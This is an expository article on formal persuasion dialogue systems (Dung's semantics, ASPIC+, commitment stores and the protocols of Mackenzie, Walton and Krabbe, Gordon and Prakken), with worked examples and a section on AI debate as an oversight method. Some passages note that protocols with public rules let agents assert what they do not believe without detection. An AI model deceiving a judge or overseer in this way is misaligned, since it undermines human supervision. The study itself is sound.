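# Formal persuasion dialogues between AI agents, and what they offer debate-style oversight

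## Persuasion dialogues, arguments and AI debate: the basic ideas

In a persuasion dialogue, two or more parties who disagree about a claim try to resolve the disagreement by argument, each hoping to persuade the others. In a formal persuasion dialogue, written rules fix what the parties may say at each point, which statements bind them afterwards, when the exchange ends and who has won. Computer scientists design such rules for software agents, which are programs that hold their own information and must interact with programs that hold different information. Since 2018, AI safety researchers have also worked on a related method called AI debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. They hope debate will let people supervise systems whose work is too hard for them to check unaided.

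Suppose one agent, the proponent, claims that John was in London this morning. The other, the opponent, doubts this and asks why. The proponent answers that somebody saw John in Holland Park, which is in London. The opponent objects that a witness, Jan, reports meeting John in Amsterdam around the same time. The proponent replies that Jan has a reason to lie, because the two are friends and John is a suspect in a robbery in Holland Park that morning. The opponent has no answer and concedes that John was in London. *The ASPIC+ framework for structured argumentation* (Modgil and Prakken, 2013) presents this example as one person's reasoning, but it divides easily between two agents.

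Such a dispute is usually considered settled when all parties share the same point of view on the disputed proposition, a definition that *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) adopts from the argumentation theorists Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe (1995). A point of view can be for, against or doubtful. The opponent can therefore settle the dispute by conceding, and the proponent can settle it by retracting, which would leave two doubters. Because the definition requires only agreement, the exchange above would end the same way and still count as resolved even if Jan told the truth and the person in Holland Park only looked like John.

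### Where persuasion sits among other dialogues

Walton and Krabbe sorted dialogues into six types by their starting situation and their goal. The table follows the version reprinted in *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007).

| Type | Starts from | Common goal | What each party wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Conflicting points of view | Resolve the conflict by verbal means | To persuade the other |
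| Negotiation | Conflicting interests and a need to cooperate | A deal | The best terms for itself |
| Inquiry | An open question nobody can answer | Knowledge that all agree on | To find a proof or destroy one |
| Deliberation | A need to act | A decision | To influence the outcome |
| Information-seeking | One party's ignorance | The spread of knowledge | To gain, pass on or hide knowledge |
| Eristic dialogue (quarrel) | Antagonism | A provisional accommodation | To hit the other and win before onlookers |

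The list was never meant to be complete. Walton later counted seven types, adding discovery, according to *The elements of argument* (2013). Real conversations also shift from one type to another. For example, two agents haggling over a price may find that they disagree about a fact, and then they need a persuasion dialogue before they can continue.

For questions of fact, inquiry is the most important type of dialogue to compare with persuasion. If neither agent had held a view about John's whereabouts, they could have pooled the sighting, the testimony and the news about the robbery and worked out the answer together. In persuasion, the parties take opposing sides. Prakken treats two-party persuasion as a zero-sum game, in which at most one side gives up and the winner is a party that kept its point of view. He suggests that being zero-sum may be the main feature that distinguishes persuasion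 from inquiry, deliberation and information-seeking.

Medieval logicians studied rule-bound disputes, but the modern subject probably began with two publications by the philosopher Charles Hamblin in 1970 and 1971. For two decades it stayed within philosophical logic and argumentation theory. In the early 1990s, researchers in AI and law realised that legal reasoning has to follow fair procedure as well as sound inference, and they took the subject up. Designers of multi-agent systems, in which many programs interact, followed because their agents kept disagreeing while negotiating or planning.

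### Facts, rules and arguments

The designer of a program that takes part in such an exchange has to define what an argument consists of. The definitions here come from ASPIC+, Modgil and Prakken's framework.

A fact is a statement that an agent uses as a starting point, such as "Jan says that he met John in Amsterdam". Facts in this sense can be wrong, so ASPIC+ separates axioms, which cannot be attacked, from ordinary premises, which can. Rules lead from facts to conclusions. A strict rule guarantees its conclusion. For example, if John was in Holland Park, and Holland Park is in London, then John was in London. A defeasible rule only creates a presumption, which an exception or a stronger argument can override. "If a witness reports something, it happened" is defeasible, because witnesses usually but not always tell the truth. Logicians write a strict rule with a single arrow, p → q, and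 a defeasible one with a double arrow, p ⇒ q.

An argument is then anything that one can build in the following way. Every fact is an argument for itself. Given some arguments, and a rule whose conditions are exactly their conclusions, applying the rule yields a larger argument for the rule's conclusion. The proponent's case for London has three layers:

- somebody reports seeing John in Holland Park (a fact);
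- the report ⇒ John was in Holland Park;
- John was in Holland Park → John was in London.

An argumentation system can do without defeasible rules by making every rule strict and adding premises such as "this witness is behaving normally", so that all the uncertainty is in the premises. A whole family of systems does this. Modgil and Prakken defend defeasible rules on the grounds that some researchers have found such translations prone to counterintuitive results, and that in practice people jump to conclusions and then argue about exceptions. The second reason seems to me the stronger one where humans are to follow the argument, though it is a reason of convenience and does not show that all-strict systems produce bad reasoning.

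In ordinary deductive logic, a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows when more premises are added. With defeasible rules, a conclusion can stop following when a new fact is added, as the claim about London does after Jan's testimony. Logicians call this kind of reasoning nonmonotonic.

### How arguments attack each other

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to attack a defeasible step. One is a rebutting argument, which supports a conclusion that conflicts with the one under attack. Jan's testimony is a rebutting argument because if John was in Amsterdam, he was not in Holland Park. It attacks the middle layer of the proponent's argument, the defeasible step from the sighting to the conclusion that John was in Holland Park. It cannot attack the last layer, because anyone who accepts that John was in Holland Park must accept that he was in London.

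An undercutting argument denies that the premises support the conclusion, without denying the conclusion itself. Jan's reason to lie, for example, removes the ground for trusting Jan but isn't evidence about where John was. Prakken's *Historical Overview of Formal Argumentation* retells Pollock's example of an object that looks red. Its look is a reason to think that it is red, until one learns that a red lamp is shining on it. The object may still be red, but its look is no longer evidence that it is.

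One can also attack a premise directly, for example by showing that Jan never said that. ASPIC+ calls this undermining. Many authors instead use "undercutting" for attacks on premises, a confusion that Prakken traces to a 1993 paper.

In ASPIC+, a rebutting or undermining attack succeeds unless its target is the stronger argument, while an undercutting attack succeeds regardless of strength. So if a sighting counts for more than hearsay, the rebuttal from Jan's testimony fails. From here on, the sighting and the testimony count as equally strong.

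### Which arguments survive

An agent that knows which arguments attack which still can't tell which ones to accept, because an attacker may itself be under attack. The standard way to work this out comes from Phan Minh Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), which ignores everything about arguments except their attacks. It represents them as a graph whose points are arguments and whose arrows are attacks.

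The London dispute has three arguments: the proponent's argument from the sighting (A), the argument from Jan's testimony (B), and the argument that Jan has a reason to lie (C). A and B attack each other, because John cannot have been in both cities at once. C attacks B, and nothing attacks C.

Dung's central notion is defence. A set of arguments S defends an argument X if, for every argument that attacks X, some member of S attacks that attacker. Let F(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The grounded extension is the smallest set that F maps to itself, and in a finite graph one finds it by starting from the empty set and applying F until nothing changes:

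1. F(∅) = {C}. The empty set defends only arguments that have no attackers, and C is the only one.
2. F({C}) = {A, C}. The sole attacker of A is B, and C attacks B, so A comes in.
3. F({A, C}) = {A, C}. B stays out, because C attacks it and nothing attacks C. The process stops.

So the grounded extension is {A, C}, and an agent that reasons this way accepts that John was in London. In the literature's terminology, C has reinstated A.

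The same calculation at earlier points of the exchange shows how each move changed the result. When A is the only argument, the agent accepts it. Once B is added, A and B attack each other, so F(∅) is empty and the agent accepts neither city. The word "smallest" in the definition matters here, because {A} and {B} also map to themselves, since each argument counterattacks the other, and a cautious reasoner has no ground for choosing between them. Dung also defined less cautious notions, including preferred extensions, which are the largest sets that contain no internal attacks and defend all their members. At this stage there are two, {A} and {B}.

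Dung's own three-argument example has the same graph. Two people whose countries are at war argue over who is blocking negotiations. One blames the other's government for refusing recognition, the other makes the same charge back, and the first then calls the other's government a terrorist government, which would excuse the refusal. The first speaker wins, on the principle "The one who has the last word laughs best". Nobody has checked the accusation of terrorism, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to. The accusation wins because the graph contains no counterargument to it.

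The same holds in the London example. Suppose the opponent could have added a fourth argument D: Jan gave his report before anyone suspected John, so the friendship gave him no reason to lie. D attacks C, and the grounded extension shrinks to {D}. Neither A nor B is now accepted, so the question of London is open again. The result can thus depend on a single argument that a party failed to think of or chose to withhold. Prakken (2025) states explicitly in *Computational Argumentation* that these definitions concern whether one is justified in accepting a proposition, not whether it is true.

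### What an agent believes and what it has said

So far we have assumed that anyone could inspect the whole graph, but in a dialogue no one has all of it. Prakken builds his history of the field on this difference, separating argumentation as inference from argumentation as dialogue. Argumentation as inference is the study of what follows from one fixed body of information. In argumentation as dialogue, the information is spread over several agents and changes as they talk, and strategy matters because agents have their own aims and do not reveal everything at the start.

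The London case shows how the two fit together. Before the conversation, the opponent knows only of Jan's testimony, so its private reasoning gives Amsterdam as the answer. The sighting leaves it in doubt, and the news about Jan's motive changes its answer to London. The dialogue supplies the new material, and at each stage the opponent runs Dung's calculation on what it has by then. An observer can also run the calculation on everything the parties have put forward, to see who is ahead at a given moment.

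That requires a record of what they have put forward. Since Hamblin, designers have given each agent a commitment store, a public list of the statements it has asserted or conceded and not withdrawn. This is separate from the agent's belief base, the facts and rules it holds privately. In *Properties and complexity of some formal inter-agent dialogues* (Parsons, Wooldridge and Amgoud, 2003), both agents' commitment stores start empty, an assertion adds a statement to the speaker's store, and each agent builds its arguments from its own belief base and the other agent's commitments. The opponent can therefore use the sighting in its own reasoning, though it had no information about it before.

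Models differ on how closely an agent's commitments must match its beliefs. Parsons and colleagues make the commitments a subset of the agent's belief base, so it never commits itself to something it does not believe. Prakken assumes no connection between the two, and gives the example of an accused who knows he is guilty but defends his innocence in court. The choice matters when these dialogues are used to check claims, because an outside observer can read the commitment store and catch an agent that contradicts itself, but cannot tell from the store whether the agent believes what it says. Under Prakken's assumption, the opponent might cite Jan's testimony while knowing that Jan had lied.

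### AI debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game in which two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the systems train by playing it against each other. People can train a system by rewarding good answers only if they can recognise a good answer, and on hard questions a flaw may be too subtle for them to find. An opponent with an incentive to find the flaw might point it out. The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. They also use complexity theory to argue that debate could in principle help a limited judge decide much harder questions than it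 could alone. The judge can also be a weaker AI model, as in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), where the aim is still to help supervisors give good training signals to systems more capable than they are. AI debate differs from a persuasion dialogue in who has to be convinced. In the London dispute it was the opponent, who had information of its own and ended the dispute by conceding. In AI debate it is the judge, and neither debater needs to change its mind. In an example about where to go on holiday, one debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. If the first then says that, on reflection, Hawaii would be better, it should lose, because Bali was a good enough answer to Alaska. Walton and Krabbe classed debate as a mixture of persuasion and quarrel, held in front of a third party.

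## The rules of a persuasion protocol

Rules for persuasion dialogues take many forms. Prakken's 2006 review provides a general specification for comparing them, which lists the parts that every dialogue system defines in some way. The specification treats a dialogue as a game whose rules determine which moves a player may make but, like the rules of chess, not how to play well. The rules are based on a principle from Carlson's work on dialogue games (1983) that logic deals with whether a statement is true, while a dialogue system deals with whether it is appropriate to make the statement at that point. That depends on whether making it brings the dialogue closer to its goal.

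### The parts of a dialogue system

Suppose Paul claims that his car is safe and Olga doubts it. The purpose of their dialogue is to resolve this conflict of opinion, and its rules have the following parts.

- The *topic language* contains the statements the parties can argue about, such as "the car is safe". Whenever it contains a statement, it also contains the negation.
- The *communication language* contains what a party can do with those statements, such as claim one or ask for reasons. A dialogue is a sequence of such moves.
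- The *participants* each have a commitment store and may have a private belief base, which can be inconsistent. Their roles are relative to the topic. Paul is the proponent of "the car is safe", Olga is the opponent, and anyone else present is a neutral third party.
- The *context* is a body of knowledge that nobody may dispute and that stays the same throughout. In a lawsuit it could be the relevant statutes.
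- The *logic* determines what counts as an argument. If it is an ordinary deductive logic, a party can attack an argument only through its premises. If it has defeasible rules, counterarguments become possible.
- The *protocol* determines which moves are legal. Mathematically, it is a function P that takes the context K and the dialogue so far, d, and returns the set P(K, d) of legal next moves.
- The *effect rules* determine how a move changes the commitment stores. The change may depend only on the move itself and on what the stores held just before it.
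- *Turn-taking rules* determine who may speak next, and they can give several parties that right at once.
- *Termination* happens when P(K, d) is empty. A designer who wants a dialogue to end in some situation therefore has to make every move illegal there.
- The *outcome rules* name a winner and a loser. A proponent can win only if it is still committed to its claim, and an opponent only if it is not committed to that claim.

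### Six moves

Most systems use some or all of six moves, though the names vary. In the table, φ and ψ stand for any statements and S for a set of statements.

| Move | What the speaker does | Usual replies | Effect on the speaker's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| claim φ | Asserts φ | why φ; claim not-φ; concede φ | Adds φ |
| why φ | Asks for reasons for φ | φ since S; retract φ | None |
| φ since S | Gives S as reasons for φ | why ψ or concede ψ, for any ψ in S | Adds at least the statements in S |
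| concede φ | Admits φ | None | Adds φ |
| retract φ | Declares no commitment to φ | None | Removes φ, if it was there |
| question φ | Asks the other party's opinion on φ | claim φ; claim not-φ; retract φ | None |

Individual protocols can add replies to this list or remove them. If the logic has defeasible rules, for instance, a party can usually answer an argument with a counterargument. In *Models of Persuasion Dialogue*, Prakken later added this reply to his own version of the table.

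The entry for "since" includes "at least" because systems differ over what else an argument commits its speaker to. Some also commit the speaker to the conclusion, because an argument can be an unprompted attack as well as support for an earlier claim. Walton and Krabbe instead add the conditional "if S, then φ", so that speakers must still answer for any step of their reasoning they leave unstated.

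A party that asks why a claim is true takes on nothing to defend, unlike one that claims the opposite. In many systems, a party must support its claim when challenged or retract it. Prakken calls this an obligation only in a loose sense, since some protocols let a party postpone its answer, or skip it once it has become irrelevant. Strictly speaking, a party only has to make some legal move on its turn.

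### The dispute about Paul's car

In Prakken's running example, Olga asks why the car is safe, and Paul answers that it has an airbag. She grants this but claims the car is not safe. When he asks why, she cites recent newspaper reports of airbags expanding without cause. Paul grants that the newspapers reported this, but objects that newspapers are unreliable sources on technology. Olga then offers a different reason, the car's very high top speed, and Paul gives up his claim that the car is safe.

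The table shows both commitment stores after each move. P marks Paul's moves and O marks Olga's. "Report" means that newspapers reported the expanding airbags, and "unreliable" means that newspapers are unreliable on technology. An argument here adds only its premises to the speaker's store.

| Move | Paul's store | Olga's store |
|---|---|---|
| P1: claim safe | safe | empty |
| O2: why safe | safe | empty |
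| P3: safe since airbag | safe, airbag | empty |
| O4: concede airbag | safe, airbag | airbag |
| O5: claim not safe | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| P6: why not safe | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe |
| O7: not safe since report | safe, airbag | airbag, not safe, report |
| P8: concede report | safe, airbag, report | airbag, not safe, report |
| P9: so what, since unreliable | safe, airbag, report, unreliable | airbag, not safe, report |
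| O10: not safe since high speed | safe, airbag, report, unreliable | airbag, not safe, report, high speed |
| P11: retract safe | airbag, report, unreliable | airbag, not safe, report, high speed |

P9 undercuts Olga's argument without showing that the car is safe, and she never replies to it. She postpones her reply by bringing up the top speed, and once Paul retracts his claim, she no longer needs to reply.

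At the end, Paul has withdrawn "safe" without accepting "not safe", so he has moved from belief to doubt, not to Olga's view. His store contains nothing about the car's speed because he neither conceded nor challenged that premise. Someone who saw only the final stores could tell that Paul had given up his claim, but would need the sequence of moves to tell which argument made him do so.

### Four design choices

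Olga concedes the airbag and makes her counterclaim in a single turn, and Paul likewise concedes the report before objecting to it. This requires a *multiple-move* protocol, which allows several moves per turn. In a *unique-move* protocol, the turn passes after every move, so a party that concedes a point can't respond to it until its next turn. This discourages concessions, which is a drawback in a dialogue meant to produce agreement.

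A protocol may also limit how often a party can reply to the same move. Paul answers O2 twice, with his argument at P3 and his retraction at P11, and Olga's two arguments can both count as answers to P6. A *unique-reply* protocol would have forbidden the second answer in each case, leaving Olga with only the weaker of her two arguments because she stated it first. Prakken (2005), in *Coherence and Flexibility in Dialogue Games for Argumentation*, gives a subtler reason for allowing several replies. Suppose the proponent moves argument A, the opponent attacks A with B, and the proponent attacks B with C. The premises of A and C together may supply a new argument D against A. Under a unique-reply rule, the opponent can't use D because it has already replied to A with B. Still, Prakken thinks that one move per turn and one reply per move may be best where time is short, since they keep the parties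 from wasting resources.

In an *immediate-response* protocol, the turn passes to a party that is now behind as soon as the speaker gets ahead. This requires a way to tell who is ahead during the dialogue. The rule keeps exchanges focused, because speakers cannot add more arguments after making the one that puts them ahead. It suits parliamentary debate poorly, because speakers there cannot interrupt each other at every point and must respond to everything in the previous speech.

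Designers also disagree about whether a move's legality may depend on what the speaker privately believes. If it never does, the protocol has a *public semantics*. Anyone with a transcript can then check that both sides kept to the rules, but the rules allow lying. Parsons and colleagues instead let an agent claim only what it can support from the information it has, to try to enforce rationality and trustworthiness as well as coherence. But a rule against insincere claims helps an outside observer only if the observer can inspect the agent's belief base or has built the agent to obey.

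### Ending by consent or by verdict

In *pure persuasion*, the parties' commitments determine the outcome. The proponent wins if all parties are committed to the claim, and the opponent wins if none are. With two parties, the dialogue therefore ends when the opponent concedes or the proponent retracts. Olga wins the dispute about the car because Paul retracts.

A stubborn player can easily avoid defeat under this outcome rule. Players seldom run out of things to say, because they can learn from each other, ask third parties or consult databases during the dialogue, and they can always challenge the premises of a new argument. Prakken concludes that realistic dialogues will often end because the parties agree to stop, and a player who never gives in may outlast the other.

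He calls every other kind of system *conflict resolution*, in which a party can lose while still standing by its claim. A court can convict a suspect who maintains his innocence, because a third party decides the case. AI debate is also conflict resolution, since a judge decides it. In a system without a judge, the proponent may win under the rules if the claim follows, in the system's logic, from what the parties have put forward. Either kind of verdict removes the reward for merely refusing to concede, but the result no longer shows that anybody was persuaded.

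### Four systems on the same points

The oldest of four well-known systems comes from Mackenzie's *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems* (1979). The computer scientist Thomas Gordon designed a game based on lawsuits and set it out in full in *The Pleadings Game* (1994). Walton and Krabbe published their "permissive persuasion dialogue" in 1995. Prakken's 2005 framework covers a family of protocols, and the table describes the one that requires every reply to be relevant.

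| | Mackenzie | Walton and Krabbe | Gordon | Prakken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves per turn | One | Several | Several | Any number of surrenders, then one attack |
| Replies per move | One | Several, all in the next turn | One | Several, also in later turns |
| Counterarguments | Only by way of a counterclaim | No | Yes | Yes |
| Retraction | Freely | Yes, unless other commitments still imply the statement | No | Only in reply to a challenge |
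| Legality depends on private attitudes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ends when | Undefined | An agreed number of turns is over | No relevant statement awaits an answer | The player to move has no legal move |
| Winner | Undefined | By concession or retraction | By logic, or a draw | By the status of the first move |

Mackenzie wanted to rule out circular arguments. His system records that a party who asks why p has challenged p, and the other party may not then use p as a reason. So if Wilma claims p, Bob asks why, Wilma answers q and Bob asks why again, Wilma cannot answer p. Another unusual rule is that a claim commits the hearer as well as the speaker until the hearer challenges it. A party can also demand that the other resolve an inconsistency in its commitments. Otherwise the rules constrain very little. Wilma may claim p, Bob may claim an unrelated q, Wilma may ask about r, Bob may deny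 r, and Wilma may then retract s, which nobody had mentioned. Prakken observes that later work said to build on this system usually adopts only some of its moves.

Mackenzie's logic also does not allow undercutting. To object to the newspaper argument, Paul has to deny the conditional "if the newspapers reported this, the car is not safe". In classical propositional logic, that denial is equivalent to "the newspapers reported this and the car is safe", which is much more than Paul meant.

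Walton and Krabbe's protocol keeps the players on topic by requiring each turn to respond to every claim, challenge and argument in the other player's last turn, and to every premise of each argument, including the unstated ones. Before the dialogue starts, each player declares some assertions, which the other may challenge, and some concessions, which it need not defend. If a player's commitments imply something the other has asserted, the player must concede it or retract one of the commitments that imply it. The players also have "dark-side" commitments, which are hidden even from themselves. Because the rules refer to these commitments, the protocol has no public semantics.

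Under these rules, Olga must either concede or challenge the unstated premise in Paul's argument, "if the car has an airbag, it is safe". If she concedes it after granting that the car has an airbag, her commitments imply that the car is safe, and she must either accept that or retract a commitment. If she challenges it, Paul has to argue for it in his next turn, which he never does in the original conversation. She wanted to say that airbags usually make cars safer but that this case is different, and a purely deductive logic gives her no way to say it. The protocol does make the hidden premise explicit, though, whereas the more permissive systems would let it stay hidden.

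Gordon's game instead models pleading, the stage of a civil lawsuit in which the parties establish what they disagree about. The players, a plaintiff and a defendant, can concede a statement, deny it, defend their own position with an argument, or declare a rule. Each statement stays open until the other side responds, and it gets only one response, so players have to lead with their best argument. A player may not deny a claim that follows from its own claims by a restricted, quickly computed kind of inference. The game ends when every relevant statement has been answered. If issues remain, the game is a draw and the case goes to trial. Otherwise, the plaintiff wins if the main claim follows from the rules and facts that the parties have built up, and the defendant wins if it does not.

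Gordon's earlier conference paper, also called *The Pleadings Game* (1993), works through an example of such a draw. Smith and Jones have each lent Miller money to buy an oil tanker, with the ship as security, and Miller has defaulted on both loans. Smith claims that he made his right to the ship legally effective by taking possession of it. Jones denies that Smith has possession and that a ship counts as "goods" under the commercial code Smith relies on. He adds that another statute, the Ship Mortgage Act, requires lenders to file a document instead. Smith replies that the code takes precedence because it is newer, and Jones answers that the Ship Mortgage Act is federal law and outranks it. By the end they agree that the ship is movable, when each statute was passed and which authority is higher. They still disagree about the main claim and five narrower matters: possession, the filing,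 whether the ship is goods, and whether two of the rules they cited are really the law. The court receives a list of these disagreements. This is the only one of the four systems in which a precise statement of the disagreement counts as a success.

### When a move is in or out

In Prakken's framework, the players can tell who is ahead at any point without waiting for one side to give up or running a separate logical calculation over everything they have put forward. They can do this because each reply must name the earlier move it answers and is classed as either an attack or a surrender. Attacks include challenges, counterarguments, and arguments given in answer to a challenge, while concessions and retractions count as surrenders.

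A move is *in* if the other party has surrendered to it, or if every attacking reply to it is out. Otherwise it is *out*. A move that nobody has answered is therefore in. A party surrenders to an argument only by conceding its conclusion, not by conceding one of its premises. The proponent is ahead whenever the dialogue's first move is in; otherwise the opponent is ahead.

The next table applies this to the car dialogue, with the same labels as before. O5 and P6 drop out because in this version Olga attacks Paul's argument directly and needs no counterclaim first. O2 attacks P1, and P3 attacks O2. O7 and O10 attack P3, and P9 attacks O7. The concessions at O4 and P8 concern only premises and change nothing.

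| After | P1 | O2 | P3 | O7 | P9 | O10 | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: claim safe | in | | | | | | Paul |
| O2: why safe | out | in | | | | | Olga |
| P3: airbag | in | out | in | | | | Paul |
| O7: newspaper report | out | in | out | in | | | Olga |
| P9: newspapers unreliable | in | out | in | out | in | | Paul |
| O10: high speed | out | in | out | out | in | in | Olga |

One works out each row from the latest replies back to the first move. In the last row, P9 and O10 are in because nobody has answered them. O7 is out because P9 attacks it. P3 was back in once P9 had defeated O7, but it is out again because of O10. O2 therefore has no successful reply, so P1 is out.

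An attacking reply is *relevant* if it changes the status of the first move. A surrender is relevant if an attack on the same target would have been. The strict version of the protocol allows only relevant replies and gives the turn to whoever is behind. After P9, Olga is behind, and O10 is relevant because it puts P1 out. She could also have asked why newspapers are unreliable, which would have put P9 out and brought O7 back in. After O10, Paul is behind. A second objection to the newspaper argument would be irrelevant, because that argument is already out and the speed argument would still defeat P3. He may attack O10, offer a new argument in reply to O2, or retract. When he retracts in reply to O2, he surrenders to it. O2 then stays in permanently, so no later move can bring P1 back in, and the dialogue ends.

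The strict rule also prevents Olga from giving both her arguments in one turn, because the first already puts her ahead. For settings where this is too restrictive, Prakken defines *weak relevance*. An attack is weakly relevant if it gives the speaker an additional way of winning or takes one away from the other side. Olga may then give both arguments in one turn, and Paul must answer both to get back ahead.

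Relevance in this sense depends only on where an argument stands in the tree of replies, not on what it is about, so "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" can be a relevant move. Relevance also doesn't stop a player from stalling. In the car dialogue, Paul could have regained the lead after O10 by asking why the top speed is high, even if he knew that it was, and he could have gone on challenging each answer. Prakken suggests no solution in the basic protocol, though his 2006 review mentions two possible additions: a fixed context, or a third party who can shift the burden of proof to the challenger.

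Another weakness comes from tying each move to its target. A retraction removes a claim from the speaker's commitment store, which covers the whole dialogue, but it answers only one challenge in one branch. If Paul had used the same premise in two arguments and retracted it in one branch, Olga could still challenge it in the other, and he could legally defend it there. Systems such as Mackenzie's and Walton and Krabbe's, in which legality depends mainly on commitments, are better at holding a party to what it has said throughout the conversation.

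They can also represent a kind of questioning that the reply structure excludes. For example, a witness testifies that a suspect was at home with him on a certain day. The prosecutor asks whether the witness is a student and whether that day was during the summer holiday, and he says yes to both. The prosecutor then asks, "Aren't all students away then?" The first two questions don't attack or surrender to anything the witness has said, and they work because he cannot see where they are leading. A protocol where every move must attack or surrender to a named target would rule them out. Walton and Krabbe's "question" move allows them, but it also allows questions that lead nowhere.

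## Three ways to change what an agent accepts: a fact, a rule, an inconsistency

A move can be legal and relevant and still persuade nobody. In a dispute about a matter of fact, something in the opponent's beliefs has to change before the opponent has a reason to accept the claim. Starting from Prakken's account of persuasion, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton (2013), in *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues*, list three ways in which this can happen:

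- One party supplies a fact that the other did not know, and the other can now deduce the claim.
- One party supplies a rule that the other did not know, with the same result.
- Somebody demonstrates an inconsistency in one party's belief base, which removes a claim or an objection to a claim.

They hold that factual persuasion needs at least one of these, and that a complicated dialogue may need all three. Each presupposes either that an agent's information is incomplete or that the agents' beliefs, taken together, are inconsistent.

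Atkinson and colleagues also give a condition for success. Let P be the proponent's belief base, O the opponent's and c the claim, and let X ⊢ c mean that one can derive c from X. At the outset, P ⊢ c holds and O ⊢ c does not. The proponent succeeds if, for some part Δ of P,

O ∪ Δ ⊢ c.

The opponent cannot derive the claim from its own beliefs, but can after adding Δ, some of the proponent's beliefs. Δ need not contain the proponent's own reasons for the claim. For example, an agent that likes a restaurant for its low prices can persuade a lover of Thai food by telling them that it serves Thai food.

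The formula fits supplying a fact or a rule, but it fits exposing an inconsistency badly. In the formula, the opponent's beliefs only grow, whereas an agent that gives up a belief ends with fewer. Atkinson and colleagues do not comment on this mismatch.

### Jane and the Thai Palace

Their running example concerns three people who need somewhere to eat. Harry wants to go to the Thai Palace, Jane to an Italian restaurant called La Zingara, and George to Nosh, which serves fast food. Each has a rule for what makes a restaurant acceptable. Harry wants Thai food, Jane wants food that is both good and healthy, and George wants good food at the lowest cost. Atkinson and colleagues write this in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and if-then rules, so readers can check exactly what each person can derive.

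Jane already believes that food is good if somebody trustworthy recommends it. Her husband is trustworthy and recommends La Zingara, and she believes that Italian food is Mediterranean and therefore healthy, so La Zingara passes. Her belief base contains nothing about the Thai Palace. Harry's contains five items that she lacks, three facts and two rules:

- the Thai Palace serves Thai food;
- a colleague recommended it;
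- the colleague is trustworthy;
- Thai food has vegetables;
- food with vegetables is healthy.

Once Jane has these, she can infer from her own rule about recommendations that the food is good. The two new rules link Thai food to vegetables and vegetables to health. Her personal rule then makes the Thai Palace acceptable. Leaving out one item at a time would show what each contributes, though this test is not part of the original example.

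| Item left out | What Jane cannot derive | What she can still derive |
|---|---|---|
| A colleague recommended it | The food is good | The food is healthy |
| The colleague is trustworthy | The food is good | The food is healthy |
| It serves Thai food | It has vegetables, so it is healthy | The food is good |
| Thai food has vegetables | It has vegetables, so it is healthy | The food is good |
| Food with vegetables is healthy | The food is healthy | The food is good and has vegetables |

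In every row, Jane does not conclude that the restaurant is acceptable, so Harry needs all five items. A missing fact stops her just as a missing rule does. But Jane can apply the rules, unlike the facts, to the next restaurant as well.

Harry learns what to supply from what Jane says. When she praises La Zingara for its good and healthy food, she reveals both of her conditions. Atkinson and colleagues define the moves so that an opponent that claims, concedes or asks about a feature becomes committed to treating that feature as one of its conditions. The proponent isn't committed in this way, and should leave out features the opponent doesn't care about. Once the Thai Palace meets Jane's conditions, she should accept it, even though La Zingara meets them too.

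### A rule that takes a belief away

George begins by arguing for Nosh. He says it must be a very good restaurant because it is popular with students. A meal there costs 7 dollars, compared with 15 at the Thai Palace and 25 at La Zingara. As long as George thinks Nosh is good, no praise of the Thai Palace can persuade him, because he would still know of a good restaurant that costs less.

Harry answers that students tend to go for cheap fast food that isn't very good. The program represents this as a rule that if students recommend a restaurant, its food is poor. George keeps his fact that students like Nosh but loses his conclusion, because the new rule turns that fact into an argument that rebuts it. Harry's correction also needs the unstated premise that food cannot be both good and poor. George's case was already weak, because his rule about recommendations requires a trustworthy source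 and his belief base does not contain the premise that students are trustworthy. Atkinson and colleagues say he made the remark hoping someone else would supply that premise.

The remaining issue is price. George points out that they would need a cab to the Thai Palace, at about ten dollars each, which brings the total there to 25 dollars. Harry replies that this is still as cheap as La Zingara, and George gives in, though he would not have if the fare had been eleven dollars.

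Atkinson and colleagues say the exchange about Nosh corrects a misconception, and conclude that all three ways occur in the conversation. They add that the correction is made by exchanging rules. George never contradicts himself, so readers need other examples to see what exposing an inconsistency involves.

### Exposing an inconsistency

In classical logic, a contradiction implies everything. Suppose that an agent believes both p and not-p, and let q be any statement at all.

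1. The agent believes p.
2. From p it follows that p or q.
3. The agent also believes not-p.
4. Since p or q holds and p does not, q follows.

An agent that believed both that Nosh is good and that it is not could derive in this way that the moon is made of cheese. An opponent with inconsistent beliefs can already derive any claim, along with its negation, so by the definition of success it needs no persuading. According to *Confrontational Manoeuvring by Pointing Out a Pragmatic Inconsistency* (2006), the proponent likewise has a winning strategy in games built on such a logic whenever the opponent's initial concessions include inconsistent statements.

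Argument-based logics can avoid this by restricting what counts as an argument. In the systems of Parsons and colleagues, as Prakken describes them, an argument is a classical proof from premises that are consistent with each other. The four-step proof above uses both p and not-p, so it is not an argument. The arguments for p and for not-p remain, and they attack each other. If neither premise has priority, neither argument enters the grounded extension, so the agent loses its beliefs in p and not-p, along with whatever depended on them, and keeps the rest.

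Brown (1992), in *Rational Inconsistency and Reasoning*, agrees that anyone who tolerates inconsistency needs a different logic, but objects that the one proposed by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher goes too far, because it gives up combining premises altogether. An agent that never combines two premises cannot show that together they lead to absurdity, and Rescher relies on arguments of that kind. The systems of Parsons and colleagues still allow such arguments, because an agent can combine any premises that are consistent with each other.

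A party that holds inconsistent beliefs may be unaware of it or prefer not to mention it, so Mackenzie's protocol lets the other party demand a correction by saying "resolve". A player whose commitments are inconsistent must then retract one of the commitments responsible. The demand also works on a player who asks why something is true when their own commitments imply it. That player must either assert it or retract one of the commitments that imply it. Both uses depend on a deliberately limited notion of *immediate consequence*. From p, "if p then q" and "if q then r", q follows immediately, but r does not. The demand therefore does not apply to a conflict several steps away until somebody has taken the steps in between.

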